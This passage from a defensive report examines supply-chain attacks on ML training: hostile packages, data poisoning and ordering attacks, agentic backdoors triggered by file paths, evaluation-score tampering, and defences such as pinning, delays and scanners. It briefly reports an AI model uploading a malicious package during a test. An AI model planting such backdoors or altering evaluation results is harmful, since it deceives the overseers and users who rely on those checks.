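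A more complicated backdoor worked less well. A model that counted the faces in a photo also learned to recognise four specific people when a trigger was present, and it was right 62% of the time.

In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three popular PyTorch projects, including Transformers, checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The tests may have improved since. Their attack slowed training and used more memory, so a team that knew exactly how long its training should take might notice.

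Recent work comes closer to a compromised package. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile add-on built for ONNX Runtime, which developers use to train and run models. The add-on strengthened the effect of poisoned images, which an attacker had altered and put in the training data. With the add-on, a single poisoned image produced a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time. Without it, poisoning 0.5% of the images in one standard dataset produced backdoors that worked at most 10% of the time.

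This attack needs both a compromised package and an accomplice who gets the image into the training data. Rahaman and colleagues tested backdoors only on image models. With language models, they tested whether the add-on could leak training settings, such as the step size for updating the weights after each batch, and it did so without error in all 19 set-ups.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a related risk for language models. It assumes that a company fine-tunes a downloaded model that comes with its own Python code. The company controls the rest of the training software, but hidden logic in the model's code is designed to let an attacker recover secrets from the fine-tuning data later by asking the finished model ordinary questions. Source review can miss some attacks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*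 (2025), a survey, describes a compromised compiler (a tool that turns a model's design into fast code) that adds hidden behaviour absent from the source.

### Harm from the order of the data

A data loader normally puts examples in a random order. The order matters because each batch changes the weights that the next batch acts on.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Batch A pulls the weight halfway to 10, and batch B pulls it halfway to 0:

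A then B: 0 → 5 → 2.5

B then A: 0 → 0 → 5

The same data gives two different models, but real training takes much smaller steps. If each batch moved the weight only 1% of the way, the results would be nearly the same, at 0.099 and 0.1. To do real damage, an attacker has to make many small differences add up.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that this can work on small models. Their attacker changed no examples and had no access to the model. The table gives the models' accuracy on new data, and the ranges cover four different orderings.

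| Task | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 categories | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| Images, 100 categories | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| News articles by topic | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column understates the damage to the image models because its figures come from each model's best point, during the first pass through the data, before the reordering began. Afterwards, these models did little better than guessing. The news classifier was less affected, and reordering whole batches had almost no effect on it.

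Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors in an image model by choosing which unaltered images went into each batch. Their best backdoor worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when they couldn't. Success varied a lot with the answer the attacker wanted, and a second trigger of the same size worked only 34% and 18% of the time, respectively.

It's doubtful that this attack would carry over to a large language model. The attacker used the first pass through the data to study it, but developers often train language models on most of their data only once, so there may be no second pass to reorder. The effect was also fairly small when *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a hostile ordering on a dataset of 60,000 examples. Accuracy fell but the model kept learning, which the paper calls a "modest availability effect".

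### The 250-document study

An attacker can also try to add harmful examples to the training data. In October 2025, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged researchers' earlier assumption that this required a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is a huge amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (the chunks of text that a tokenizer produces) per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every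 combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

With 100 documents the backdoor failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which for the largest model is

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training data.

Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned finished models. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread through the data, and mostly failed when they were all at the start. This is some evidence that order affects language models too, although the test involved moving poisoned examples, not reordering clean data.

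The study's main limitation is that gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

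The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant in every setting either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough but 400 were not. Without any clean data, even 100,000 poisoned examples almost always failed. So more clean data sometimes helps the attacker.

According to Anthropic, attackers' main difficulty was already getting their text into the training data, not producing enough of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about

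250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Hostile code inside the training software doesn't face this obstacle. The altered code in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments made its own poisoned examples as the model trained.

There may already be one real case of poisoning through public data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public GitHub repositories, and that this text later let users get around DeepSeek R1's safety training. Their source is an article Pliny co-wrote, so this isn't independent confirmation. The case also didn't involve a compromised package.

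### Do backdoors survive the rest of training?

The most relevant follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), included post-training and tested a more dangerous behaviour. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

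The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. They gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Model size (weights) | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
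|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the figures look high, since an agent that ran the command on 8% of independent tries would score about 93%. But a popular agent gets far more than 32 tries, so the measure is reasonable for judging the danger. The increase with model size is more worrying, since all three models saw the same amount of poisoned data.

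The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks (for the largest model, 58.5% poisoned and 58.3% clean), so the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

A 0.1% dose is about 500,000 documents here, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the attack worked on only 1.4% of tasks. That was a single run with the less effective trigger, so it is weak evidence about how few documents an attacker would need.

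Other studies differ on how well backdoors survive. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-weight model and to 49% in a 3-billion-weight one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, didn't remove what was left. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model which answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage in models with up to 8 billion weights. Post-training can therefore weaken or switch off some backdoors, but a lab couldn't count on it to remove one it didn't know about.

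### Tampering with scores

Hostile code in an evaluation package could alter the questions, the model's answers or the marks.

A small change would be hard to see. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the uncertainty in its score from the choice of questions alone is about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

Changing the marks on ten questions would move the score by one point, which developers could easily attribute to chance. But a one-point difference could still decide which of two similar checkpoints they keep. In safety tests, a few results can matter even more. If a model did something dangerous in 5 of 1,000 tests, it would appear to have a perfect record if those five results were lost.

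Rescoring the saved answers with separate software would catch this kind of change, as long as the hostile package hadn't altered those too. Outsiders also test released models with their own tools and would probably notice a large discrepancy, but they can't test the many internal checkpoints a lab scores during development.

There are no altered scores in the public accounts of package attacks, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments. Rahaman and colleagues describe a version of their add-on that changes a clean model's output while the model is running. A benchmark run through that software would measure the altered output. Arif and colleagues tested a wrapper that changed answers after the model had written them.

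An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor may not need to alter the model's scores, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models passed ordinary benchmarks with their scores unaltered. Altering scores would be more useful for hiding general sabotage or making a dangerous model look safe.

### Could this work at a frontier lab?

There are good reasons to doubt that such an attack would work against a frontier lab. The lab's training code is private, and the author of a small package usually can't see how the lab uses it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker needed to know the task and the likely model designs, and the malicious code had to fit into the program around it. A mistake could crash a job running on thousands of chips, and engineers would then look for the cause.

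The hostile code would also have to go undetected. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that people can find this kind of backdoor by inspecting the source code. Labs also run many small experiments before a big training run, which gives them more chances to notice something odd.

Some tampering is easy to detect. Banerjee and Aarne write that adding random noise to a model's weights makes the loss jump, which is obvious when compared with the losses recorded for saved checkpoints. They describe poisoning public data from outside as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control what gets through the lab's filters. They also think criminals have little reason to bother, since ransomware and data theft pay better. The known package attacks are consistent with this view.

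These arguments are stronger against sabotage than against backdoors. A jump in the loss would reveal crude damage, but the backdoors in these studies barely changed accuracy. Rerunning the training is also a weak safeguard. A full run costs millions of dollars even for a model like Olmo 3. Two runs on GPUs can also give slightly different results without any tampering, so a small difference wouldn't prove that someone had interfered.

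Stolen source code weakens the argument from secrecy. Attackers have reached internal repositories at OpenAI and a code system at Mistral, though neither company has reported the theft of its core training code. Someone with that code could learn which packages a lab uses and what its automated tests check. Banerjee and Aarne similarly note that an attacker with internal access could study a lab's data filters and write examples that pass them. They add that labs probably check post-training data less carefully than text from the public web.

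Long access would help too. Most of the hostile releases on PyPI and npm lasted hours, which is enough time to steal a password but very little time to learn how a lab trains its models. The xz attacker spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer. An attacker that patient could wait for the right training run and fix mistakes, but would still have to make changes that survive post-training and stay unnoticed through every software update.

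Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers because they have the money, the skill and a strategic motive. Their report doesn't cover attempts to slow a rival by putting bugs in its training software, but they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially during an AI arms race between the US and China. Such sabotage would take less precision than planting a backdoor, and engineers might mistake the damage for ordinary bugs.

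## Which defences would have stopped the known attacks?

In most of the known attacks, the attacker published a malicious release and collected whatever credentials they could, and the release was removed within hours. Some fairly simple precautions work well against this kind of attack, though each has a weak point. A patient attacker who wanted to sabotage a training run would be hard to stop.

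### Pinning

Pinning a package to an exact version keeps out every later version. A company that had pinned LiteLLM before March 2026 would have kept installing its old version while the hostile ones were on PyPI.

Pinning a version number doesn't guarantee what gets installed, though. One release on PyPI can include several files, such as separate wheels for Linux and Windows, and for years anyone with publishing rights could add a new file to an old release. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have poisoned a version that people had already pinned. In July, PyPI closed this gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The change affected few projects, since only 56 of 15,000 popular ones had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release that old.

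It's unclear whether anyone has used the trick. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's advice on supply-chain attacks, says attackers used it against LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI knows of no case, and it is more likely to be right because it has the upload records.

A hash protects against swapped files however old the release is. It would also have stopped the fake torchtriton, because its contents differed from those of PyTorch's file. A version pin might not have, because the uploader chooses the version number. PyPI warns that the popular command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a proper lockfile, because it records versions but no hashes.

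A lockfile can record a hostile release if someone updates it while that release is available. An engineer who updated LiteLLM during the two and a half hours of the March attack would have recorded the hostile release with a valid hash. Never updating is also dangerous, because old versions keep their known flaws. Everyone has to take new releases eventually, and how soon they do it matters a lot.

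### Release-age delays

A release-age delay makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age and take the newest of the rest. Most of the main tools for Python and JavaScript, including pip, uv, npm and pnpm, added this setting between September 2025 and April 2026, according to a list by Willison (2026).

Suppose a company makes 1,000 unpinned installs of a package each day, spread evenly, and a hostile version is up for two hours. The number of installs that receive it is

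1,000 × 2/24 ≈ 83.

With a seven-day delay, none of them do, as long as somebody else finds the problem within the week.

A small team has less exposure, but not as little as one might hope. With ten installs at random times of day, the chance that at least one falls within those two hours is

1 − (22/24)¹⁰ ≈ 58%.

The delay fails when a hostile release goes unnoticed for longer than the delay lasts. The xz backdoor was public for 34 days before Freund reported it. At 1,000 installs a day, a company with a seven-day delay would still have made

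(34 − 7) × 1,000 = 27,000

hostile installs, compared with 34,000 without one.

The xz case is unusual, at least among discovered attacks. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, including those on Axios and LiteLLM and the later part of the Ultralytics attack. They involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40.

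These figures probably overstate the benefit of delays a little, because they come from public write-ups, which leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical delay.

There's no agreement on how long to wait. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies this with a review of 21 incidents, in which a delay could have kept out most of the short-lived releases. Three days would not have been enough for torchtriton, which was available for about five days.

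Before there was a default delay, most people who chose their own picked a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a delay by the end of April. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days.

Developers can easily believe a delay is protecting them when it isn't. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project whose four-day delay did nothing because the project had used the wrong name for the setting. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that older package managers silently ignore the setting. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro notes that they still install a newer release if no older one fits. A delay on Python packages also doesn't cover Docker images, which the LiteLLM attackers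 also published in October.

### Objections to waiting

The best-known objection is that delays depend on other people going first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who install new releases immediately act as unpaid testers, and that everyone else stays safe because the testers get hacked. If everybody waited a week, hostile releases might take a week longer to come to light. insanitybit (2025), a blogger who also opposes delays, accepts that they are easy to set up but disputes that they have no drawbacks or are very effective.

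Security companies examine new releases straight away, so some attacks can be found without anyone being hacked first. A researcher reported the TanStack releases about 20 minutes after they appeared, according to devtake, and another spotted October's LiteLLM release after 26 minutes. But March's LiteLLM attack was discovered because a bug in the malware crashed a user's computer. Trend Micro thinks the attackers would still be stealing secrets unnoticed if the malware had been better written.

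That is probably too pessimistic. When the same group hit Telnyx three days later, reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine, though by then everyone was on the alert. PyPI still took 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload to quarantine the package, longer than it took for LiteLLM.

Many people also install new releases early. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. So a lab that adopts a delay today gets most of the benefit, although the benefit would shrink if everyone did the same.

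*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days so that scanners and volunteers can examine it before anyone can install it. Debian already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. This seems better than having every project set its own delay, because it would protect people who had never heard of the problem. It would also give maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make, such as October's LiteLLM release, which came out while the people who could remove it were asleep. But the registries would have to run the queue and decide which releases could skip it. Until they do, a lab can only control its own settings.

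The other main objection is that a delay holds back security fixes. Willison, who supports delays, concedes that every extra hour gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw. AI makes this more pressing, because it finds flaws faster and attackers can use a published fix to work out where to look.

A delay matters more to teams that already update quickly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed vulnerabilities. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that had set up its regular updates. Adding seven days would increase the median by about 6% for the first group and about 67% for the second.

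Teams can avoid most of this drawback by exempting urgent fixes. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that the three-day wait applies only to routine updates and Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately. Dependabot identifies security updates from published advisories, so a fix that a maintainer releases without an advisory still has to wait.

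People can also make an exception by hand. In pip, an engineer sets the delay to zero days for one command and names the exact version, as in this example from PyPI:

```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D simplepackage==26.3.31
```

The setting applies to the whole command, so pip may also fetch brand-new versions of that package's dependencies. Another installer, uv, can exempt a single package.

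An exemption should name a version, not just a package. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a different check that blocked a genuine Axios release, 0.30.3. Exempting all of Axios in response would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. The study found 290 projects with exemptions for whole packages.

On balance, the case for delaying new releases is strong, provided somebody watches for security advisories and can approve a fix the same day. Without that person, a delay that protects against malicious releases also leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer.

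### Registry proxies

Delays and lockfiles work only where people have set them up. A single `pip install litellm` on a personal laptop, outside any project, bypasses both. A company can fix this with a registry proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from PyPI or npm for the company's machines. If the machines can't reach the public registries directly, the company can apply one delay to everyone. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend this arrangement, with a quarantine for new releases.

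A company can also set its proxy to allow only approved packages, listed by name or by exact version. A list of names wouldn't stop a bad release of LiteLLM if LiteLLM were already approved. It would have stopped the Axios attack, though, because the hostile code came in a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, that nobody would have had a reason to approve. A list of exact versions works like a lockfile for the whole company and is much safer, but somebody has to review every update, and researchers who can't get a package within a few hours will look for a way around the proxy.

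A proxy can also keep serving a package after the public registry has deleted it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found over 4,500 malicious packages on the major public mirrors of PyPI, which keep copies in a similar way. The mirrors run by Tsinghua University and Tencent removed theirs after the researchers told them. A company that runs a proxy needs to delete bad releases from its own store as soon as PyPI or npm does.

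### How well do malware scanners work?

Many companies scan packages before allowing them in. Two numbers describe how good a scanner is. Recall is the share of malicious packages that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged packages that really are malicious. Researchers often combine them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. These are some of their results:

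| Tool | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with reports on known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace where data goes | 89.9% | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning | 65.6% | 99.9% | 79.2% |
| Packj, without running the code | List of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% | 66.7% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 98.2% | 61.2% |

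Malicious and harmless packages use many of the same functions. For example, a build script and a reverse shell can both run system commands. Packj flags nearly everything that could do harm, so about half its warnings are false. SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard gave the model examples of known malware to compare the code with, and caught more than twice as much.

The precision figures are too optimistic for everyday use, because nearly half the packages in the test were malicious. *MalGuard* (2025) checked 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and confirmed 113 as malicious. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages in Guo and colleagues' test, or about 1.5%. With the same error rates on the PyPI uploads, it would catch

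113 × 93.8% ≈ 106 malicious packages

and raise

64,235 × 1.5% ≈ 960 false alarms.

The true number might be lower, since the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms.

Detectors tuned for few false alarms have done better in real trials. MalGuard's own detector flagged 144 packages to find those 113, and most of the false alarms were people's test uploads. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages. Each day, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, a workload one person could manage. Neither trial could measure how many malicious packages the detector missed.

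Scanners also become less effective over time. One version of SAP scored 87% on malware from 2021 but 39% on malware from 2023, because attackers had started writing shorter code that looked more like ordinary packages. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to hide what they did, which suggests that attackers haven't yet had much reason to.

None of these scores is likely to carry over to an attack like the one on LiteLLM. Most malicious packages on PyPI are small, new and worthless, while the LiteLLM attackers added a little hostile code to a large package that people already used. PyPI treats this as a different kind of malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4% of its newly detected malicious packages acted during installation, whereas the hostile code in the LiteLLM releases ran when Python started or a program imported the package.

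### Language models as malware detectors

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models detect malicious packages. It used five kinds of prompt and up to three temperatures (a setting for how random a model's answers are). Average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for a small version of Google's Gemma to 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

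The models rarely missed malware but often flagged harmless packages. In 51% of the set-ups, most of the flagged packages were harmless. Adding a few worked examples to plain instructions cut the average score from 0.74 to 0.23. One Qwen model went from 0 to a perfect score when only the temperature changed.

The study's dataset has 4,070 packages, but Ryan and colleagues used only 103 of them for this task, and only 10 of those were malicious. Missing one malicious package would lower recall by ten percentage points, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. The harmless packages were also short, at most 260 lines of code, and the models saw one file from each. But the best model in the test dates from April 2025, and current models are much better at reading code. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to pick out packages for a person to check, which is sensible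 given the number of false alarms.

A scanner that runs packages to see what they do needs protection too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded during a test. A security company's scanner installed the package and was compromised by it.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

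Trusted publishing, which a package's developers have to set up, would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM. It doesn't help when the attacker controls the release job, as happened at TanStack. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm releases, across 46 packages, that attackers published through the projects' own trusted-publishing set-ups.

People who install packages can check provenance attestations, and a missing one can be a useful warning. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, including both hostile versions of Axios. It would have missed LiteLLM in March, because LiteLLM had no attestations at the time. The attackers could also have got 15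 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

The rule sometimes blocks legitimate packages. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A one-day delay would have kept out more than twice as many malicious releases as the rule. But the two work well together, because the rule flagged all five releases that the delay would have let through.

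Even a valid attestation shows only which account or job published a release, not whether the owner meant to publish it. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), by a maintainer whom the Axios attackers also approached, makes this point well, but it wrongly calls the provenance of the hostile Axios release valid. Santos-Grueiro found that the release had none.

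The newsletter recommends that a second maintainer approve each release of a very popular package. That would probably have stopped the Axios attack, in which the attacker controlled one person's computer. It wouldn't have stopped October's attack on LiteLLM, in which the attacker had tokens for two engineers and for an owner who could remove the rule. Approval has to require something the attacker can't steal along with everything else, such as a physical security key.

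### Limiting the damage

Some defences limit what hostile code can do once it gets in. One is to let machines connect only to approved outside addresses. Malware that steals a password then has trouble sending it out, and a backdoor can't fetch new instructions. This suits training clusters, which have little reason to contact unfamiliar websites. It works less well for build machines, which often need GitHub and npm, because a worm like the one in the TanStack attack can use those same sites to spread. It also does little to prevent damage inside the network. The March LiteLLM malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, and code that altered a training run wouldn't need an outside connection.

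Companies can also limit what a malicious package can steal by keeping publishing tokens and signing certificates out of any build job that installs packages from the internet. That job can pass the finished program to a separate job that installs nothing and only signs or publishes it. Neither LiteLLM's build in March nor OpenAI's Mac signing job had this separation.

Vanderlee and Carrera also recommend related measures. Build machines should run one job and then be deleted, so that malware can't remain for the next job. Signing keys should stay inside special hardware, which can sign a file without revealing the key. Personal tokens and keys for automated access should last no more than seven days, whereas the leaked key that started October's attack on LiteLLM still worked after 136 days.

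Separating jobs works only if they are fully separate, and TanStack's jobs shared a cache. InfoQ reports that TanStack has since cleared its caches, removed the unsafe job patterns and pinned its build steps.

### The defences against seven attacks

The table below applies each defence to seven of the known attacks. It leaves out Xinference, Lightning and mistralai because it isn't clear how the attackers got publishing access. "Limited" means the defence would have reduced either the harm or the chance of infection. Except where noted, the marks are for an organisation that had set up the defence properly beforehand and would otherwise have installed the hostile release.

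| Defence | Would have stopped | Would have limited | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version pin | Ultralytics, both LiteLLM attacks, Axios, TanStack: the hostile versions were new | torchtriton: a fake can copy a version number, but might not match | xz: Python and npm pins don't cover Linux system tools |
| Lockfile with hashes | All except xz: the hostile files would not have matched | — | xz: same reason as for version pins |
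| Seven-day delay | All except xz: others found the problem within a week | — | xz: nobody noticed for 34 days |
| Proxy with approved names | torchtriton: the proxy could tie the name to PyTorch's server. Axios: the new dependency wasn't approved | — | Ultralytics, both LiteLLM attacks, TanStack: the names were already approved. xz: it came with Linux |
| Malware scanning | — | All except xz: a scanner might have caught the theft or mining code | xz: the code was too well hidden |
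| Provenance check | Axios: the usual evidence was missing | Ultralytics: only the last two releases lacked it | torchtriton, LiteLLM in March: no earlier evidence to compare. TanStack, LiteLLM in October: the real release job published them. xz: a real maintainer published it |
| Trusted publishing, by the package's developers | LiteLLM in March: no long-lived token to steal | Ultralytics: with no old token, the last two releases would have failed | torchtriton: nobody stole a credential. Axios: the attacker had the maintainer's account. TanStack, LiteLLM in October: the attacker used the release job. xz: a real maintainer published it |
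| Limits on outgoing connections | — | All except xz: stolen data, remote control and mining all need a connection | xz: the backdoor waited for incoming logins |
| Secrets kept away from build jobs | LiteLLM in March: in LiteLLM's own build, the scanner could not have read the token | torchtriton, LiteLLM in October, Axios, TanStack: less to steal | Ultralytics: mining needs only computing power. xz: the backdoor needed no secrets |

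Hashes and delays have the best records, and they complement each other because a lockfile protects a team between updates and a delay protects it when it updates. The other defences matter more for attacks that last longer than the delay, or that begin with something other than a new package, such as the key that LiteLLM left in a public repository.

None of these defences would have stopped the xz attack, but a much longer delay did protect most Linux users, because stable versions of Linux adopt new software slowly. A lab could update its system tools just as slowly without losing much. Staying months behind on PyTorch would be much harder, because new releases often add support for new chips and make training faster.

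## How do frontier labs vet and pin the packages they use?

Pinning and release-age delays protect a lab only on the machines where it has set them up. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their controls on outside packages, but neither account includes the share of dependencies that the lab pins. Much of the public information comes from the labs or from a company that sells to one of them.

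### Anthropic

Socket, which sells software for checking open-source packages, has published a case study of how Anthropic approves new ones. It's marketing material, so its favourable numbers need some caution. It is undated but was online by October 2025.

Anthropic's engineers used to review dependencies by hand. Ziyad Edher, one of those engineers, told Socket that each review took 15 minutes and that they did 5 to 10 a day. That adds up to between

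5 × 15 = 75 minutes and 10 × 15 = 150 minutes

a day, or about 6 to 12 hours in a five-day week. Fifteen minutes is enough to look up who maintains a package and whether it runs code during installation, but nowhere near enough to read a large one.

The newer process has three steps:

1. A developer requests a package through an internal tool.
2. Socket's software scores the package.
3. If the scores are above set thresholds, the developer gets the package automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it.

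Socket reports that this cut manual review by 95% and saves security engineers over five hours a week. It describes the 95% both as the share of reviews it automated and as the reduction in time spent on them. The reduction in time is probably smaller than the share automated, because the packages left for people to review are likely the difficult ones.

Neither figure measures security. Socket doesn't give the thresholds or say how many malicious packages its software blocked or missed at Anthropic. Edher thought the software was probably "much better than me manually reviewing the seventh dependency of the day", which is plausible because people, unlike software, get tired.

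It's also unclear whether Anthropic's automated process checks new versions of approved packages. LiteLLM was a popular package that a lab could have approved long before attackers compromised it. Anthropic's process might have stopped the hostile releases if it scores every new version, but would have let them through if it approves packages only by name. Edher mentioned updates as part of the old workload, so Anthropic apparently reviewed at least some of them by hand, but Socket describes the automated process only for new packages.

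Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, gave a broader account in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. An AI agent that writes code can also choose packages, so people may never review some of those choices. Clinton's list of threats includes a poisoned dependency that an agent trusts.

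Anthropic has moved its coding from laptops to remote virtual machines, where agents can connect only to approved outside addresses. Clinton explains that this leaves only a few monitored services through which anyone could send out stolen data. This limit would have hampered most known attacks, though a worm that spreads through GitHub could still get out if GitHub is on the approved list.

Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, check proposed code changes. Staff test new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. People still have to approve changes to some of the codebase. These reviews are less useful against a malicious package, because the change that adds it may be only a new version number in a lockfile, with the malicious code stored elsewhere.

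Anthropic also regularly scans its dependencies and supply chain for vulnerabilities. Clinton doesn't mention pinning, lockfiles or release-age delays. The omission is only slight evidence that Anthropic lacks them, since the article is mostly about the risks of AI-written code.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) covers the machines that train models in more detail. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and tightened the isolation around its workloads. Training and evaluation have "typically" run in sandboxes separate from its production systems, but Anthropic doesn't explain the exceptions.

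This push began in early April, within days of the Axios attack. Anthropic attributes it to the growing abilities of its models and its heavy use of AI agents, not to package attacks. The block makes it much harder to steal from the clusters, but not much harder to tamper with a training run.

### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its package controls more specifically, largely because it had two incidents to explain. After the Axios attack, it fixed the settings of the signing job that had downloaded the malicious release. It later said it had sped up three broader measures: better protection for the credentials in its build system, package-manager settings that include a minimum release age, and software that checks the provenance of new packages.

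The TanStack attack reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's account of the attack doesn't give the length of the delay, the number of machines that already had it, or a date for finishing the work. Still, the account is good evidence that OpenAI had started using delays by May 2026, because companies have little reason to invent a half-finished security project.

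Both incidents involved ordinary company systems. The best source on research systems is the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. It describes a system that gives each training or evaluation run using it an isolated container, a restricted environment where a model can use tools and install packages. The containers were designed to fetch packages from internal mirrors instead of public registries. One of these mirrors used Artifactory, a registry proxy made by JFrog.

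OpenAI wanted the mirrors to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. The mirrors could also give OpenAI one place to block a bad release, although it doesn't report using them that way.

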